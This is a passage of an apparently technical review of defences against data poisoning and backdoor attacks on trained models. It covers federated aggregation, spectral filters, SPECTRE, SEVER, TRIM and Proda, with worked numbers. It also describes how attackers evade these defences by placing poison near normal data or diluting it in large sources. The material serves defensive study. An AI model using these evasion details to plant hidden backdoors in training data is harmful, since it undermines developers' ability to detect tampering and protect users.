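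Yu and Fang recognise that an attacker can gain a lot while barely affecting the model's accuracy, so they also measure the effective poison rate. Informally, this is how easily a class of models can distinguish the true distribution from the data that the method effectively trains on. It measures a backdoor better than accuracy does, but it is still a proportion. If a few hundred examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a low effective poison rate in a large pool doesn't rule one out.

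For sources that are alike, Yu and Fang bound the loss caused by the attack at an order of

1/√m + √(d/(Nm))

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the flexibility of the class of models. As the number of sources grows, this approaches 1/√m, and they prove that no method can achieve a better order. Konstantinov and colleagues had left a gap between an upper bound of order α/√m and a lower bound of order α/m. For a fixed α, the new lower bound indicates that the slower rate is the right one, so halving the damage requires four times as many examples from each source.

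If the honest sources differ, the bound has an additional term, 1/√κ, where κ (which Yu and Fang call γ) is larger the more alike the sources are. The lower bound has the same term. The term doesn't depend on N or m, so collecting more data can't remove it.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with both flipped labels and backdoors. They compared the method with three rules for combining the clients' gradients: the geometric median, Krum and iterative filtering. A client's gradient is the direction in which its data would move the model. Krum uses only the gradient with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. Iterative filtering repeatedly removes or downweights the gradients that stand out most.

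Yu and Fang report higher accuracy on clean test data and fewer successful attacks than with any of these rules, for both similar and dissimilar sources. Their tests with flipped labels on MNIST used sources of 30 to 120 images. They argue that a poisoned dataset can be easier to recognise than the gradient computed from it, and show a case where comparing datasets clearly separates the poisoned client but comparing gradients does not. This is encouraging for a laboratory, which has the datasets. But images with ten labels are much simpler than written answers, and these attacks probably changed a large share of the bad clients' data.

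### Honest sources that differ

The discrepancy filter rejects a source if its data is far from that of more than half of the other sources. This excludes saboteurs, but also honest vendors who supply unusual data, such as text in a minority dialect or questions about tax law that nobody else covers.

Collecting more data makes these false alarms more likely. Suppose an honest dialect vendor's scores are all 0.3 higher than everyone else's because the scoring model predicts the dialect slightly less well. The vendor's true discrepancy from the other sources is 0.12. With 500 examples per source, the threshold is 0.134 and the vendor has a reasonable chance of passing. With 5,000 per source, the threshold falls to 0.042 and the vendor is almost certain to fail. The filter is correct that the vendor's data is different, but it can't determine intent from that difference.

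One solution is to compare sources only with others of the same type, such as medical vendors with other medical vendors. The majority condition then has to hold within every group. With three medical vendors, at most one may be corrupt. With two, the developer can see that they disagree but not which is corrupt, and with one there is nothing to compare.

Differences among honest sources also weaken the theoretical guarantees. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove that the breakdown point is then below the usual one half, so a minority of bad sources can defeat every method. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) considers bad clients that follow the training procedure exactly but choose the distribution their examples come from. Even then, if the honest clients' data differ, some error remains however long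 training continues.

Suppose two of 20 vendors supply data in a dialect the others don't cover, and as many as two vendors may be corrupt. The data can't show whether these two are honest specialists or saboteurs posing as specialists. A method that ignores them therefore risks failing to learn the dialect, while one that includes them risks learning the poison.

A robust rule is sometimes worse than the ordinary mean. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the mean withstands poisoned labels better than the leading robust rules if the clients' data differ enough, and that its error is then of the best possible order. Robust rules are designed for clients that can send anything, but an attacker who can only change labels usually has a more limited effect on the update. Discarding unusual honest clients can then do more damage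 than the attack. This is a reason for a laboratory to use comparisons between sources to decide which ones to investigate, without automatically excluding them from training.

### Hiding among unusual sources

Attackers can exploit the variation among honest sources. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) tests an attack called "A little is enough", in which the bad clients compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, then all send the mean shifted by at most two standard deviations in every coordinate. No coordinate looks extreme, and the attackers can make larger shifts undetected when the honest clients differ more. The density power divergence has the same weakness, because the damage from poison placed 2σ from the true mean grows in proportion to σ.

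The table shows an image classifier's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when three of the ten clients are bad. In the label-flipping attack, the bad clients swap the labels in their data and otherwise follow the procedure. In the sign-flipping attack, they reverse their updates. Before applying Krum or the geometric median, Ergisi and colleagues averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, which usually makes these rules more robust.

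| Rule | Similar data, "A little is enough" | Dissimilar data, no attack | Dissimilar data, "A little is enough" | Dissimilar data, labels flipped | Dissimilar data, signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 79 | 70 | 24 | 55 | 64 |
| Geometric median | 81 | 77 | 12 | 69 | 51 |
| Krum | 80 | 70 | 19 | 52 | 40 |
| PRODIGY | 84 | 66 | 57 | 58 | 47 |

The attack does little harm when the sources have similar data, but when their data differ, it reduces the accuracy of Krum and the geometric median to close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

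Ergisi and colleagues' method, PRODIGY, does much better because it also penalizes excessive similarity. It gives each client a proximity score, which is high if the client's update is close to other clients' updates. This score ignores the nearest neighbours, so colluding clients can't raise it by sending copies of one another's updates. A separate dissimilarity score is low if the client and its nearest neighbours are almost identical. PRODIGY multiplies the two scores, sets the lowest products to zero, and uses the rest as weights to average the updates.

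The same idea could help find colluding vendors, since honest vendors rarely send near-identical data. But it would also cast suspicion on honest vendors who had copied the same public website.

When the malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates, the ordinary mean did better than any of the robust rules. Ergisi and colleagues looked at the distances between updates in one such run and found that a malicious client was closer to an honest client than another honest client was, so any rule based on those distances could flag the wrong client.

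The "A little is enough" attack requires control over the updates, so flipped labels are a better guide to what a data vendor could do. With flipped labels, the geometric median beat the ordinary mean by 14 points in the table, but the mean was slightly better when Ergisi and colleagues trained without momentum, a way of smoothing updates over time. On a dataset of handwriting from different people, nearly all the robust rules were clearly better than the mean. This is consistent with the theorem in favour of the mean, which applies only when the clients' data differ enough, but it shows that developers can't assume their own sources differ that much.

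### How many sources to suspect

PRODIGY removes as many clients as the developer believes are bad, and works best if that number is right. Krum and the trimmed mean also need it. Write f for the true number of bad clients and f̂ for the developer's estimate. If f̂ is too low, training can diverge. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* shows that an estimate that is too high has a cost as well. In the worst case, the remaining error is proportional to

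G²·f̂/(N − f − f̂)

where G measures how much the honest clients differ. With 20 clients of which one is bad, the fraction is 0.06 if the developer assumes one bad client, 0.36 if they assume five, and 0.9 if they assume nine.

The proof that this error is unavoidable uses no sabotage, only f̂ clients whose data favours a different model from everyone else's. A rule that can withstand f̂ bad clients may ignore these clients, and if they are honest, the trained model learns nothing from their data. This is the dialect problem again, and the error disappears only when G is zero.

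In experiments with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, the bad clients sent random numbers and the server used a trimmed mean that dropped f̂ values at each end. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

| Bad clients assumed | None bad, very dissimilar data | None bad, similar data | Four bad, very dissimilar data | Four bad, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
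| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When clients are similar, it is clearly better to overestimate the number of bad ones. Assuming seven bad clients when there are none lowers performance by about 2 points, while assuming three when there are four ruins the model. When clients are very dissimilar, the same overestimate lowers performance by 22 points.

The consequences are worse if the developer wants to accuse someone. A method that always removes the f̂ most unusual sources will flag f̂ sources even if every source is honest. The discrepancy filter and the source-estimate test use thresholds instead, so they don't have to flag any source. But those thresholds assume that honest sources differ only by chance. A developer who doesn't know how much honest vendors normally differ has to guess that amount instead of guessing f̂.

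### What a small trusted dataset adds

The majority condition is no longer necessary if the developer has some data that is known to be clean. Konstantinov and Lampert compute the discrepancy dᵢ between each source and a small trusted dataset, then choose source weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢ·dᵢ + λ·√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The sum Σ wᵢ·dᵢ favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the square root favours spreading the weight over many examples. If λ is very large, every example counts equally, as in ordinary training on the merged data. If λ is close to zero, only the source nearest to the trusted data counts. Cross-validation on the trusted data sets λ, which avoids the problem of poison in the held-out examples.

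One experiment used animal photographs divided into 60 groups of 500. One group served as trusted data, and some of the other 59 were corrupted, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. The 85 classification tasks and six kinds of corruption made 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupt, the method was clearly better than the geometric median of separately trained models in 504 combinations, and never clearly worse. It was also clearly better than training on the trusted data alone in 442 combinations, so the nine clean sources still helped. With all 59 corrupt, it did as well as training on the trusted data alone. Methods that rely on a majority of sources being clean could not achieve these results, although the corruption in these tests affected whole sources and was not designed to escape detection.

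In another experiment, the task was to classify reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. Each product in turn supplied 100 trusted reviews, and each of the other products served as a source of 100 more.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 28.9% |
| Trusted data only | 30.1% |
| All data merged | 31.2% |
| Geometric median of separate models | 32.9% |
| Robust loss on merged data | 35.3% |

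The robust loss, a modified logistic loss from 1982 that limits the influence of badly fitting examples, did worst. Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that it did poorly in similar tests because the loss is not convex and training got stuck. The density power divergence is a different loss, but it is not convex in general either. The comparison gives no support to using a robust loss in place of the origin tags, though it doesn't prove that robust losses are bad for pooled data.

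All these reviews were honest. In a smaller test, the trusted reviews were of one book, and the sources were reviews of other books and of unrelated products such as USB drives. The method kept performing well as unrelated products replaced the books, because it relied on the sources useful for judging book reviews. A low weight therefore means a source is unlike the trusted data, not that someone has tampered with it. The developer can use this to protect unusual vendors. For example, including vetted examples of the minority dialect in the trusted dataset will make an honest dialect vendor's data look less out of place.

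Federated learning has similar methods. The Byzantine-resilient version of the algorithm in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* keeps a small vetted dataset on the server and uses it to compute a trusted direction for each round of training. The algorithm rotates each client's update toward that direction and rescales it, which relaxes the usual limit on the proportion of malicious clients. It corrects updates instead of rejecting clients, so it doesn't produce a list of suspects, but the angle between a client's update and the trusted direction could serve as a suspicion score. An earlier method, FLTrust, uses that angle to weight each update.

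The size of the trusted dataset limits how much poison a comparison can reveal. With 20 sources, 100 trusted examples and the simple cut-off rules, a source's discrepancy has to exceed about 0.18 before chance is an unlikely explanation, even if the source has a million examples. The source could therefore poison more than a sixth of its data without being detected. With 10,000 trusted examples, this threshold falls to about 0.02, but a source with a million examples could still contain nearly 20,000 undetected poisoned ones. Someone would also have to vet all 10,000 trusted examples by hand.

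## Finding outliers in high-dimensional representations

A test that reduces each example to one number, such as its loss, misses poisoned examples whose losses look normal. A neural network also encodes each example as a representation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the poisoned examples may stand out there. They may do so along only one direction, so the first task is to find that direction. Methods that do this have removed backdoors from image classifiers, sometimes completely.

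### Why overall distance fails

Suppose clean representations have 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, and each coordinate independently follows the standard normal distribution. The squared length of a clean vector then has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. Shifting an example by 5σ in one direction adds about 25 to its squared length, so about a quarter of clean examples are longer than a typical poisoned one. But only about one clean example in 3.5 million lies more than 5σ from the mean in the direction of the shift.

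No choice of β fixes this, because under a normal model with equal spread in all directions, an example's weight depends only on its distance from the centre. For a given centre, every β therefore ranks the examples in the same order. At β = 0.5, the shift divides the weight by about 500, but one standard deviation of ordinary variation in squared length changes it by a factor of about 18,000. The much smaller β that Li and colleagues used for client updates avoids such large changes, but a shift in one direction then barely changes the weight, as with clients.

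### The top direction of the covariance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction from the covariance, which records how much the data varies in every direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and the poison's mean differs from the clean mean by a vector Δ. The pooled mean moves by εΔ, so the clean examples now centre on −εΔ relative to it and the poisoned ones on (1−ε)Δ. Averaging the squares of these offsets gives the extra covariance:

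(1−ε)·ε²·ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1−ε)²·ΔΔᵀ = ε(1−ε)·ΔΔᵀ

The matrix ΔΔᵀ adds variance only along Δ. With ε at 5% and a shift of 5σ, the variance along Δ rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 2.2, while the variance in orthogonal directions stays near 1.

In a finite sample, some direction always has extra variance by chance. With 10,000 clean vectors of 768 coordinates, the highest variance in any direction is about 1.6. The 500 poisoned examples raise the maximum to about 2.3, so they stand out, but a smaller number might not. By a standard result about random matrices, the top direction is informative about the poison only if the number of poisoned examples exceeds roughly

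√(p·n)/Δ²

where p is the number of coordinates, n is the size of the pool and Δ is in units of σ. For a 5σ shift, that is about 110 examples in a pool of 10,000 and 350 in a pool of 100,000. An attacker who needs 250 examples could therefore hide them in a pool of more than about 50,000. This is the same square-root dilution that weakens the average-weight test.

Tran and colleagues' algorithm takes the pooled data and an upper bound on ε.

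1. Train a network on the pool.
2. For each label, collect the representations from a late layer and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared position along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, up to a share of 1.5ε, and retrain from scratch.

In the 768-coordinate case, if the search finds the direction exactly, removing 750 examples catches all but about four of the 500 poisoned ones but also discards about 250 clean ones.

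Tran and colleagues call the two groups separable if some threshold along the top direction has less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones within it. They prove that this holds whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the highest variance of either group in any direction. At ε = 5% the shift must be about 11σ, so the 5σ example doesn't qualify. However, the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because the proof allows for distributions with much heavier tails than the normal. With normal data and the right direction, a threshold of 2.5σ cuts off about 1.5% of clean examples and misses about 1.2% of poisoned ones. The condition also gets stricter as poison gets rarer. At ε = 0.25%, the required shift is 49σ.

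The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues took images from one label, added a small mark such as a coloured pixel, and inserted 250 or 500 of them under another label. The lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped heavily, but the top direction clearly separated them. In their worst run with the main network, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering. Retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, presumably because 57 images were too few to install the backdoor. The rate for a model trained on clean data was 1.2%.

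The method failed on the images themselves because the signal appears only once a network has learned to use the trigger. A developer who also wants to use density weights would need to compute those early in training and the representations at the end.

### Robust covariance and whitening

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images. The backdoor worked 63% of the time with no defence and 83% of the time after Tran and colleagues' filter, which removed clean images and left the poison.

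Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, construct a case where a filter that picks the direction of highest variance removes only clean examples. Clean data varies a lot in every direction except one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that narrow direction. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in the narrow direction and 100 in all others, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie at 5. The poison raises the variance in the narrow direction to only about 2, so the filter picks another direction, in which the poison sits at the centre, and removes clean examples from the extremes. Removing 750 of 10,000 examples this way raises the poisoned share from 5% to 5.4%.

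Whitening the data with the pool's own covariance rescales it to a variance of 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, so the direction of highest variance is then essentially random. With the covariance of the clean data alone, the poisoned direction keeps its variance of 2.2 while the others drop to about 1. The developer doesn't know which examples are clean, so they have to estimate this covariance robustly.

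Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, first reduces the representations to the k directions with the highest variance. It then robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance and uses them to whiten all the data. It scores each example by a compromise between squared length, which counts all directions equally, and squared position along the top direction. As before, the method removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε share of examples and retrains. With 500 poisoned images in the single-pixel attack, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while the compromise left none.

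The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed. In the three-pixel attack, the attacker splits the poisoned images into three groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all three pixels together at test time. This spreads the signal over several directions. The two-wave attack does the same with two faint wave patterns.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
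|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

After retraining with SPECTRE, the attack success rate was below 1% in every pixel and wave test.

These results are better than the theory can explain. Robust covariance estimation for normal data needs on the order of p²/ε² examples. The representations in these experiments had 4,096 coordinates, so at ε = 5% the formula requires billions of examples, but each label had about 5,000. Even with k = 20 in place of p, it requires 160,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. More recent work hasn't removed this requirement. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm with error of order ε·log(1/ε), but it still needs about p²/ε² examples.

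The results also depend heavily on k, the number of directions kept. If k is too small, the poisoned direction may be dropped, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate breaks down. Fixing k at 20 removed 77% of the poison on average, but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and keep the one that gives the highest average score after whitening, since poison that stands out raises the average. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case.

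The density power divergence can also provide a robust covariance estimate. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis using Density Power Divergence*, Roy, Basu and Ghosh (2023) use the MDPDE to estimate the directions of greatest variance, with a breakdown bound that again doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. They tested it on credit card fraud and other data, but not on backdoors. It would be a natural replacement for the robust step in SPECTRE. However, their estimator still weights each example by its overall distance, measured in units of the fitted spread, so with hundreds of coordinates it would have trouble downweighting examples that are shifted in one direction.

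### Searching the gradients instead

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar search to the gradients of individual examples. To change the model much, a small group of bad examples needs large gradients that point the same way, and this creates extra variance in that direction. The method trains the model, computes every example's gradient at the trained parameters, and removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest along the direction of greatest variance. It then retrains and repeats.

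If there is enough data and the variance of the honest gradients is at most σ² in every direction, SEVER finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, apart from the learner's own error. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few directions with large honest variance. SPECTRE addresses this problem with robust whitening.

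The SEVER paper compares its method with simpler filters that remove examples with an extreme input, a high loss or a large gradient. The spam detection experiment used 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features each, and the error without poison was 3%. With 1% poison, SEVER's error was at most 7.3% under every attack tested, while each of the other filters had an error of at least 13.4% under at least one attack. With 3% poison, SEVER's error reached 13.5% because some poisoned emails were initially classified correctly and had no gradient. The filter could detect them only after it had removed others, and a third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less.

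Density weights could fail where the loss filter did, because in regression with normal errors the examples with the highest loss get the lowest weight. In one of the regression experiments, the poisoned examples had losses well inside the normal range after ordinary training, so weights computed from that fit would have missed them. A robust fit might do better if it leaves larger residuals on the poisoned examples.

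SEVER targets attacks that damage accuracy. Tran and colleagues found that it and related methods couldn't reliably detect the poisoned images in their backdoor attacks. This is likely because a network that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny.

### What robust mean estimation guarantees

SEVER and the spectral filters draw on algorithms for estimating a mean in many dimensions. Hopkins and colleagues describe a basic version, which removes examples far out along the direction of highest variance and repeats until no direction has more variance than clean data should. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the estimate is within order √ε·σ of the true mean. If the clean data is normally distributed, an efficient algorithm can reach order ε·σ. These rates can't be improved and don't depend on the number of coordinates.

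At ε = 5%, these rates are about 0.22σ and 0.05σ, ignoring constants. A filter that removes only unusually long vectors does far worse, because an attacker can shift all the poisoned vectors in the same direction while keeping their lengths normal. This moves the mean by ε√p·σ, or about 1.4σ with 768 coordinates.

The √ε rate is unavoidable because rare honest data can look exactly like poison. If 95% of a dataset is at 0 and 5% is at 4.5, the 5% could come from an attacker or could be honest. The variance of the honest data is below 1 in either case, but the true mean is 0 if the 5% is poison and 0.225 if it is honest. No algorithm can tell from the data which mean is correct.

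Even when half or more of the data is bad, an algorithm can return a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a single clean example can be enough to choose among them, so even a tiny trusted dataset can help.

### Totalling scores by source

All these methods score individual examples, but a developer with origin tags can average the scores within each source. In the twenty-source example, suppose the corrupt source shifts 25 of its 500 representations by 5σ along one direction. The average squared position along that direction is then 2.25 for this source and about 1 for the others, a difference of 20 standard errors. The average squared length differs by only 0.7 standard errors.

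But the developer must find the direction first, and searching the whole pool requires about 110 examples, far more than 25. Searching each source separately lowers the requirement to about 26. Reducing the representations to 20 directions lowers it to about 18 for the whole pool, if the poisoned direction is among the 20.

A direction chosen because the data varies along it will also fit some noise, which inflates the scores. The developer can avoid this by finding the direction on half of each source's examples and scoring the other half. Holding out whole sources works for density weights but would be a mistake here, because if only one source is corrupt, a direction found without that source will not reflect the poisoned data.

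Another option is to average the representations within each source and look for outliers among the averages. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, show that tools from high-dimensional robust estimation can handle data that arrives in batches from users, some of them malicious. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, prove that when a fraction α of the batches is bad, removing bad batches can reduce the error in the estimated distribution from order α to about α/√m, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of examples per batch. With 500 examples per source, the error falls roughly 22-fold. But the number of sources must be at least of order 1/α², multiplied by a measure of how complex the distribution is. At α = 5% that means hundreds of sources or more, so the theorem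 is more relevant when the sources are annotators than when they are vendors.

Wang and colleagues tested averaging in federated learning, with SPECTRE as the filter. Each client had about 100 images of handwritten digits, and each bad client also had 10 poisoned ones. The filter alone was not enough, because it missed a few bad clients in each round and their influence accumulated. When 3% of clients were bad, the attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried. A developer who keeps training on new deliveries from the same vendors could face the same problem. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model only on clients that passed the filter, stopped its training early, and used it to check any prediction of the attacker's target label.

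The table shows the attack success rate of this combined system with 15% of clients bad.

| What the filter scored | Clients with similar data | Each client a different writer |
|---|---|---|
| Each image with the target label | – | 1% |
| Each client's average over the target label | 0.7% | 3% |
| Each client's average over all images | 2% | 57% |

About half of a bad client's images with the target label were poisoned, but only about a tenth of all its images. The poison therefore had much less effect on the overall average, and differences between honest writers hid it. A vendor's average over thousands of varied prompts would probably dilute a backdoor even more. Scoring examples individually and then adding up the scores looks safer, though it still requires groups of comparable examples. Image labels provide these groups automatically, but a developer working with free-form text would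 have to create them, for instance by type of task.

### Separation in the representation

Any scoring rule can detect poison only if it is far from clean data in the chosen representation, relative to how much the clean data varies in that direction. For SPECTRE, Wang and colleagues derive a precise condition by assuming that clean and poisoned representations are both normally distributed and that the poison is less spread out than the clean data. The filter can reduce the poisoned share from α to the order of α³ if the whitened shift exceeds a constant times √(log(1/α) + ξ), where ξ is below 1 and limits the poison's relative spread. Unlike Tran and colleagues' separation condition, this one barely tightens as poison becomes rarer. However, the theorem requires on the order of p²/α³ vectors.

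A filter can sometimes separate poisoned examples from clean ones even when the clean data is varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and planted images of cars in it. Their filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. But cats and dogs are much more alike than medical advice and computer code, and the attacks weren't designed to disguise the representations. Hopkins and colleagues warn that poison can also distort the representation so much that clean and poisoned examples are no longer geometrically distinguishable. The filter is then no longer guaranteed to work, and they describe defending against such attacks as an open problem.

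## Why poisons close to normal data defeat robust estimators

A robust estimator gives little weight to improbable examples, so an attacker who expects such an estimator can send more probable examples. Against the minimum density power divergence estimator, poison is most effective well inside the range of ordinary data. Poison there can move the estimate further than it would move a plain mean, and the weights are little help in identifying which source sent it. Inconspicuous poison does less damage per example in attacks that try to make the whole model worse, but that gives developers little reassurance against a narrow backdoor.

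### The attacker's best position

For a normal mean with known σ, an example's influence on the estimate peaks at a distance of σ/√β from the centre. Its weight there is exp(−1/2), or 61% of the maximum, whatever β is. The developer's choice of β therefore changes the attacker's best position but not the weight a poisoned example keeps there.

At β = 0.5 the best position for a poison is 1.41σ, and about one in six honest examples lies further out. The table shows how far each estimate moves, in units of σ, when 10% of the pool sits at one point.

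| Position of the poison | Ordinary mean | Median | MDPDE, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1.41σ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2σ | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3σ | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 4σ | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 8σ | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The MDPDE is by far the best of the three against distant poison but the worst at 1.41σ. Its weights reduce the pull of poison there to 61% of its pull on an ordinary mean. But clean examples in the tails also lose weight, which reduces the clean data's resistance to 54% of its value for the mean. When a small amount of poison is placed where it shifts the MDPDE most, the MDPDE does worse than the mean if β is above about 0.40.

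Keeping β secret from attackers doesn't help much. Poison at 1σ has half of the maximum influence if β is 0.1, 91% if β is 0.5, and all of it if β is 1.

An attacker can do more damage in regression, because an extreme input with an unremarkable output can have unlimited influence. *Robust Density Power Divergence Estimates for Panel Data Models* (2021) finds the same weakness with repeated measurements of the same units. In linear regression, the attacker can hold the residual at σ/√β, which keeps the weight at 61%, while the pull on the slope grows in proportion to the input. No choice of β prevents this, so the developer has to limit or downweight extreme inputs separately.

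### Near-normal poison in the twenty-source example

In the average-weight test, 25 poisoned examples at 3σ lower the corrupt source's average by 4.0 standard errors, past the detection threshold of 2.8. At 1.41σ, 25 examples lower it by only 1.2 standard errors, and the test catches the source about 5% of the time. The attacker could place about 60 poisoned examples at 1.41σ before the chance of detection reached 50%, compared with 18 at 3σ.

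A poisoned example 0.90σ from the centre has the same weight as the average clean example, so adding more of them doesn't lower the source's average weight. Each one still has 86% of the maximum influence on the estimate. Poison closer to the centre than this makes its source look cleaner than the honest ones.

Poison close to normal data is also easier to hide by dilution. An attacker with 250 poisoned examples at 1.41σ has an even chance of escaping the test in a source of about 8,700 examples, compared with the 100,000 needed at 3σ.

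The developer can close part of this gap by also testing each source's mean. If all 500 examples are at 0.90σ, the average weight looks normal, but the source's mean is 20 standard errors from its expected value. To stay below this test's threshold of 3.0 standard errors, a single source can shift its own mean by at most about 0.13σ and the pooled mean by less than 0.01σ, so an attacker can barely move the average. But 25 examples at 1.41σ shift the source's mean by only 1.6 standard errors, so an attacker who just needs 25 examples to reach the training set passes both tests.

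The table shows the effect of raising β, the obvious thing to try. The two middle columns show the shift when 10% of the pool sits at the attacker's best position for that β. The last two columns show the average-weight signal, in standard errors, from 25 poisoned examples in a source of 500.

| β | Best position | Shift of the MDPDE | Shift of the mean | Signal at 1.41σ | Signal at 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
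| 0.1 | 3.16σ | 0.25σ | 0.32σ | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.41σ | 0.17σ | 0.14σ | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0.19σ | 0.10σ | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 0.22σ | 0.07σ | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the fit because moderately distant poison stops being a useful option for the attacker, but above 0.5 the worst-case shift grows again. Detection hardly improves at any value. The signal from near-normal poison rises slightly, the signal from poison at 3σ falls by two thirds, and the distance at which poison has the same average weight as clean data only moves from 0.98σ to 0.74σ. The underlying problem is that an example's weight depends only on its score, and many clean examples have the same score as the poison.

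### TRIM and Proda

Other defences remove suspicious examples outright, and most of the evidence on near-normal poison concerns these. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, introduced one called TRIM for linear regression. The developer supplies the number of poisoned examples, and TRIM does the rest:

1. Fit the model to a random subset of the same size as the clean data.
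2. Keep that many examples with the smallest residuals, and refit.
3. Repeat step 2 until the loss stops changing.

Trimming in effect gives every example a weight of 1 or 0. Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the best possible trimmed fit. If there is one poisoned example for every five clean ones, there is a subset containing 80% of the clean examples on which the fit's mean squared error is at most 1.25 times the loss of a model trained without poison. The algorithm can stop at a worse fit, to which the bound doesn't apply, but in most of their experiments the error was within 1% of the clean model's. Without a defence, the same kind of attack changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by an average of 93% for three quarters of patients.

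Jagielski and colleagues also report that TRIM resists poison distributed like the training data, but their test was not very demanding. The attack drew points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the clean data, then pushed their values to the ends of the allowed ranges, which made the final points extreme.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents Proda, which relies on drawing a small group of examples that happens to contain no poison. It draws many random groups and fits a line to each. For each line, it keeps the closest examples, as many as should be clean in the full dataset, and refits. It then chooses the fit with the smallest error. If 20% of the data is poisoned, drawing 29 groups of five examples reduces the chance that every group contains poison to one in 100,000. Groups of 20 require about 1,000 draws for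 the same chance. Since a group needs more examples than the model has inputs, a model with 88 inputs would need about five billion groups.

Both methods need an estimate of how much poison there is. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) ran TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10% and found that the prediction error rose when the estimate was too low or too high. A low estimate leaves poison in, and a high one discards clean examples that may contain structure the model needs. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming 20% as a worst case, and argue that with Proda this mainly increases computing time.

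According to both papers, some near-normal poison will survive the filter, but only points that fit the clean pattern, and those points do little harm.

### An attacker with two objectives

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested that answer with an attacker who seeks both damage and stealth. Damage is measured as the model's error on clean data. The measure of detectability is lowest for poison about one standard deviation of the residuals above or below the clean model's predictions. A setting between 0 and 1 balances the two objectives. At 1 only damage matters, and at 0.1 stealth matters most. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so someone who also knew the defence could presumably do better.

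They didn't test the MDPDE, but it would probably defend poorly against this attack because, at β = 0.5, an example one standard deviation from the fit keeps 78% of the maximum weight.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression models on four datasets covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The datasets had between 253 and 9,868 training examples and between 13 and 88 inputs. They also attacked small neural networks on the first two datasets. They raised the poisoned share in steps from 0% to 45% and measured how much each defence reduced the prediction error compared with no defence.

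At the stealthiest setting, most defences produced a higher error than training on all the data, poison included. TRIM, Proda and the gradient filter SEVER tended to work when there was little poison and fail when there was a lot. Huber's robust loss did poorly on every dataset except the one on appliances. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The attack harmed the neural networks more than linear regression, and on the loan data the defences also helped the neural networks less.

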